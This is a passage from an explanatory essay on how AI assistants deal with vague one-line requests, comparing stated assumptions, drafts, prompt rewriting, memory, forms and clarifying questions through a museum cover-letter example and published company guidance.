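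average cost = 3 + 0.30 × [30*n* + 300(1 − *n*)]

Stating the assumption is better than asking if users notice more than about 79 percent of wrong guesses. The time lost by stating it is about 20 seconds when users notice 90 percent of wrong guesses, and about 53 seconds when they notice only half.

People may well miss a wrong assumption even when it is stated. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, most participants failed to name a mistake that they could have found by checking the answer against a list on the screen. A wrong guess should be easier to catch when a line such as "I've assumed you have no career break" points to it. Zheng and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on a model's answers when the answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, and another study in which explanations made people rely on answers more. A stated assumption resembles both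 an expression of uncertainty and an explanation, so it could make a reader either more careful or more trusting.

The note also has to be short. A cover letter contains dozens of guesses, and a list of them all would be longer than the letter. The assistant has to pick the few that matter most, which is difficult for models that underestimate how much information they are missing.

### Several versions, or a rough draft

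A system can settle an ambiguity without asking a question by writing two versions of the letter and letting the applicant pick the one they meant. Offering versions also helps with tone, because people often recognise the right tone when they see it. Li and colleagues' email experiment showed that an example can reveal a preference that someone has described wrongly.

But the number of possible versions grows quickly. If a letter leaves five yes-or-no choices open, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations, and few people would read more than two or three, so the assistant has to guess which choices matter. Two letters that differ only in warmth don't help this applicant if neither mentions teaching. Users also need a standard for choosing between versions. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants did little better than chance when they chose among the conditions a chatbot had suggested,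 even with a written scenario in front of them.

A rough draft helps with the parts of a request that the user hasn't decided on. The applicant may read an opening paragraph that skips from school to the present and realise that the gap needs explaining. Asking about their preferences wouldn't have uncovered this, because they had none until they saw the paragraph. Real users often revise a request after a first attempt, which is consistent with this, though the logs can't show how many of them were discovering what they wanted.

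The draft can also do harm. People may settle for it and make only small changes, as Subramonyam and colleagues warned. If the draft is wrong, it can also lower the quality of the model's later answers, even after the user has supplied every fact. A short, visibly unfinished draft should reduce both problems, though this is an inference.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a variation from March 2026 in which GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan at the start of its work, and the user can correct it before the answer is finished. A plan for the museum letter might read "open with enthusiasm for the collection, then office experience", and the applicant could object to the office experience right away. OpenAI presents this as a way to get a better result in fewer turns but gives no figures.

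### Suggesting a fuller prompt

A second model can rewrite a short request before the chatbot answers it. The museum request might become "Write a one-page cover letter for an advertised museum post, in a warm but professional tone, with an emphasis on relevant experience". The rewrite is still a guess at what the applicant wants, so they can correct it only if the system shows it to them. They might replace "relevant experience" with "nine years of primary teaching".

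In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, tested hidden rewriting on old conversations. They took English WildChat conversations in which a user had shown dissatisfaction and found the message that had produced the disappointing answer. A model rewrote that message using the conversation up to that point, and a chatbot answered the new version. GPT-4o then judged whether the new answer was better than the original.

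When GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the answering, the new answer won 79.6 percent of the time and lost 19.1 percent. Writing tasks had the lowest win rate, 73.3 percent. Rewrites also worked better later in a conversation, when the model had more context. With GPT-4o mini, for example, the win rate was 68 percent in conversations with fewer than five turns and 81 percent in longer ones.

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of rewriting. The old answers came from the chatbots in the log, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the new ones came from GPT-4o. The newer model would presumably have won some of these comparisons even with the user's original words. Results for a small model, Llama 3 8B, show how much the answering model matters.

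| Model that rewrote the message | Model that answered | New answer won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 36.5% |

When the same small model did the rewriting, a stronger answering model raised the win rate by 22 points. The top two rows show that rewrite quality also matters. There is no comparison with GPT-4o answering the original message. If GPT-4o would have won 70 percent of the time without rewriting, good rewriting raised the win rate by about 10 points and poor rewriting lowered it by 11.

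Sarkar and colleagues also checked 100 rewrites by hand. They judged that 74 percent clearly kept the user's intent, 21 percent kept it somewhat, and 5 percent did worse. About three quarters of the rewrites involved assumptions, which they rated "very" plausible in 65 percent of cases, but plausible assumptions didn't clearly lead to better answers. In software conversations, the rewrites that kept the intent mostly tidied the structure or cut words, while those that lost it had often tried to make the request more specific. Since rewriting was safest when it added the least, it is a poor remedy for a one-line request with no earlier conversation to draw on. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that early in a conversation the model should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing.

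The test involved no users, and the researchers judged intent themselves. They acknowledge that a live comparison with real users would be the proper test. It could also examine whether people who see fuller versions of their requests start to write them without help, which they seldom learn to do from ordinary use.

### Using memory

An assistant with memory saves facts from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones. If the applicant once asked for help with lesson plans, its memory may already include the teaching. Memory can also remove the need for a question. When a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", OpenAI wants the model to answer directly if its memory shows that they follow the San Francisco Giants, and otherwise to ask which of three teams they mean.

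Memory works for facts about a user that stay the same. Jo and colleagues object that this kind of personalisation treats the user as having a fixed profile. It can learn that someone codes in Python or likes bullet points, but people's needs also change from task to task. Someone who wants blunt emails at work may not want a blunt cover letter. Memory can also go out of date, and on a shared account it can describe somebody else.

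A system can also have a fact about the user and not use it well. Jo and colleagues gave two research models a set of requests with and without background about the user. In one request, a student asked for advice about putting off maths homework. When the background added that the student was clinically depressed, had a very full schedule and had to graduate that semester, CollabLLM, one of the two models, offered reassurance and then fairly standard productivity tips, such as working in short timed sessions. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to assume that remembering more about a user makes answers fit them better.

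Memory poses a particular risk for the museum letter, because the applicant may have told the assistant about their father during a bad week, with no thought of job applications. A letter that mentions him uses private information to make a choice the applicant had not yet made. They can delete the sentence if they read the letter carefully, but if the assistant's memory of the gap only makes the tone humbler, they may never find out why.

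### Showing choices and forms

A form asks for what most people doing the task would need to say. For a cover letter, that could be a box for the advert, a place to upload a CV, and buttons for length and tone. People can recognise an answer without having to think of the question. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which people felt less effort and more trust when a chatbot explained what it had failed to understand and offered options for what to do next. Bing's clickable questions are the closest large-scale evidence, although clicks don't prove that a question helped.

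Forms fail when they leave out the important detail. Few designers of a cover-letter form would think to include "two years caring for a parent". Buttons also encourage people to answer when they have no preference, so an applicant who has never thought about tone may pick "confident" and get a letter that doesn't sound like them. And a general-purpose assistant would need a different form for each task. Jo and colleagues point out that most interface research of this kind covers a single activity, such as programming or brainstorming, and uses small samples.

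Forms are more useful when an agent acts for the user, because users tend not to notice when it crosses a limit they didn't state. OpenAI proposes that an agent and its user agree on a "scope of autonomy" before work starts, and that the system record it in fields such as the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London and doesn't mention money. The agent proposes a plan with a $4,000 budget, assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, and waits for approval. The user hadn't thought of a limit, but can easily tell whether $4,000 is too much.

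Such a plan can still omit a constraint that matters to the user. Someone who must avoid a particular airline can say so when the agent asks for corrections, and the record has a free-text field for such details, but the user has to think to mention it. OpenAI also warns that too many confirmation requests could train people to approve everything automatically, and the form would then no longer protect them.

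An agent can also choose an action that is easy to undo. Asked to clear out old promotional emails, it can archive them instead of deleting them, so the user can recover any they wanted to keep. Microsoft's design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* recommends more generally that a system unsure of the user's goal should either check what they mean or do less.

### Is there always an answer to recover?

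Most of these designs, like most clarifying questions, assume that the user already has an answer. Methods that train models to ask questions also assume this, since their simulated users have a list of details hidden from the model. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from 2016, formalizes the assumption by modeling a person who knows what they value and a machine that learns it by interacting with them.

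Jo and colleagues think this is the wrong picture for much of what people bring to assistants. In their view, a prompt is often an early sign of a goal that is still forming, and an assistant that treats it as a finished instruction commits the user to something too soon. They call this a "Fantasia interaction", after the 1940 film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and it floods the room. (The broom is an odd choice of example. Mickey knew what he wanted and forgot to say when to stop, which is a missing detail.)

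They give three behavioral causes of underspecified prompts. First, people prefer quick results to slow planning and fall back on simple rules when a task feels overwhelming, so an applicant with a deadline tonight types one line. Second, people have a poor idea of what the assistant can do. Some expect it to work out what they mean, while others don't realise that it could interview them about their experience instead of writing the letter. Third, people often have tacit knowledge of what they want, which they can't put into words until they see some possibilities. The product can make this worse. Jo and colleagues note that a subscriber pays nothing extra for another prompt, which encourages people to try again quickly instead of thinking.

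The paper describes three ways in which the result can go wrong:

- In **premature execution**, the assistant does the task before the user has worked out what they want. The applicant gets a full letter and then spends longer repairing it than they would have spent planning.
- In **false satisfaction**, the user is pleased at the time but worse off later. Jo and colleagues' example is a burnt-out person who asks for productivity tips, gets good ones, and goes on burning out.
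- In **anchoring**, the first output limits what the user considers afterwards. The applicant edits the letter's sentences but never tries opening with a story from the classroom.

As a remedy, they want an assistant to choose among four actions: show other ways it could help, ask for missing information, help the user form a goal, or go ahead and write. For the museum letter, helping to form a goal might mean asking which day in the classroom the applicant would most like to talk about at an interview. They also suggest that a general assistant should recognise the kind of task, know the stages people usually go through in it, and judge which stage the user has reached. A writer still looking for ideas needs different help from one polishing sentences.

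### How well does the argument hold up?

The paper is a position paper, and its own evidence is thin. The researchers wrote the prompts and background information, sent them to CollabLLM and to Star-Gate, another model trained to ask questions, and judged the replies themselves, with no users involved. Their examples do show that a model can ask bad questions. Given a paragraph from a children's story and a request to improve it, Star-Gate asked about the user's "background, preferences, interests, or social life". But results from two research models are weak evidence about current commercial assistants.

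The cases also show how hard it is to define the right amount of help. Jo and colleagues criticise Star-Gate for asking unnecessary questions when a request is "immediately answerable", with examples including the story paragraph and a book proposal. Yet their ideal assistant also starts with questions in both cases. For the book proposal, it would ask what the publisher expects, how old the readers are, which books are comparable and what level of English the user wants. These questions are better than Star-Gate's, but a user in a hurry might find them just as unwelcome.

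Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which prompting people to deliberate made them less likely to over-rely on an AI's advice, but also made them like the system less. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Jo and colleagues might call that preference present bias, and sometimes they would be right, but an applicant who needs six letters by midnight may have sensibly decided that adequate ones are enough.

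False satisfaction is the hardest of the three failures to establish, because someone has to decide that a satisfied user is wrong. The user's later judgment would be the fairest evidence. Researchers could ask people a month later whether they still stood by the letter, and compare those who got a draft at once with those who first got help thinking. Jo and colleagues suggest measuring anchoring by how closely the final text resembles the assistant's first suggestion. This measure would also need a comparison group, since a final letter can resemble the first draft simply because the draft was good.

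An assistant that helps people form goals can also steer them. If it offers three ways to present a career break, it leaves out others, and if it asks "What did caring for your father teach you?", it suggests that he belongs in the letter. Li and colleagues found no sign that five minutes of GPT-4's questions had changed people's judgments, which is mildly reassuring, but those questions were about things like which articles to read. OpenAI tells its models to assume by default that users want to learn and improve themselves, to mention briefly if a conversation seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. OpenAI also acknowledges that a lack of openness can leave people feeling "subtly steered in unintended directions".

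Each side of the dispute is right about a different part of the letter. The advertised post and the nine years of teaching are facts, and the quickest way to get them is to ask or look them up. But the user hasn't decided how to handle the career break, and asking "Should I mention it?" doesn't help them decide. Jo and colleagues' argument is strongest when the user has to stand behind the result, as with a personal statement, and weakest when an adequate result will do. Their argument is hard to apply because a one-line prompt doesn't show which parts are undecided, and they admit that prompts are very weak evidence of what a user is thinking.

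### What the companies tell their models to do

The companies' published instructions mostly favour answering first. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to look for missing information in files or on the web before asking the user. The model should normally attempt the request and say what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the task is too unclear. It should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

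The document makes exceptions for personal writing. If someone asks for help with a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask about the tone and any special memories, and a generic card beginning "My Dearest [Husband's Name]" counts as a violation. The museum letter is more like the card than like the request about colleges in Rochester, so OpenAI's models should presumably ask about it. This version dates from October 2025. OpenAI's August 2026 changes added a section on being clear about a model's capabilities and limits, which could help people who send links that the assistant can't open.

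Anthropic gives Claude slightly different instructions. *System prompts* contains the text that the company adds to the start of conversations in its apps. In a 2025 version, Anthropic tells Claude to do its best with an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, which tracks changes to the text, shows both instructions still in place in April 2026. If Claude followed them literally, it would draft the museum letter and then ask one question. The public text isn't a complete guide to what Claude reads, because for current models Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats without web search.

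Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants Claude to have, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It says Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and it warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. That warning applies to any assistant that tries to help people form their goals.

Assistants ask more questions before long tasks, which makes sense because a wrong guess could waste many minutes of work. Zheng and colleagues cite product documentation from both companies, including OpenAI's pages on its deep research tool, as evidence that assistants increasingly ask before they start.

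OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes tests of whether its models follow the document, using scenarios that cover as many of the document's rules as possible. It reports that newer models comply better. The company also says that its models don't yet fully match the document, which usually describes behavior OpenAI hopes they will reach within about three months. These tests can show that a model asked about the Valentine's card, but not whether the person got a better card or would have preferred a draft.

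The document's advice to tell users how an answer could be improved can also work badly even when models follow it. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…". An applicant may welcome an offer to add their teaching experience to the first letter, but stop reading such offers by the tenth.
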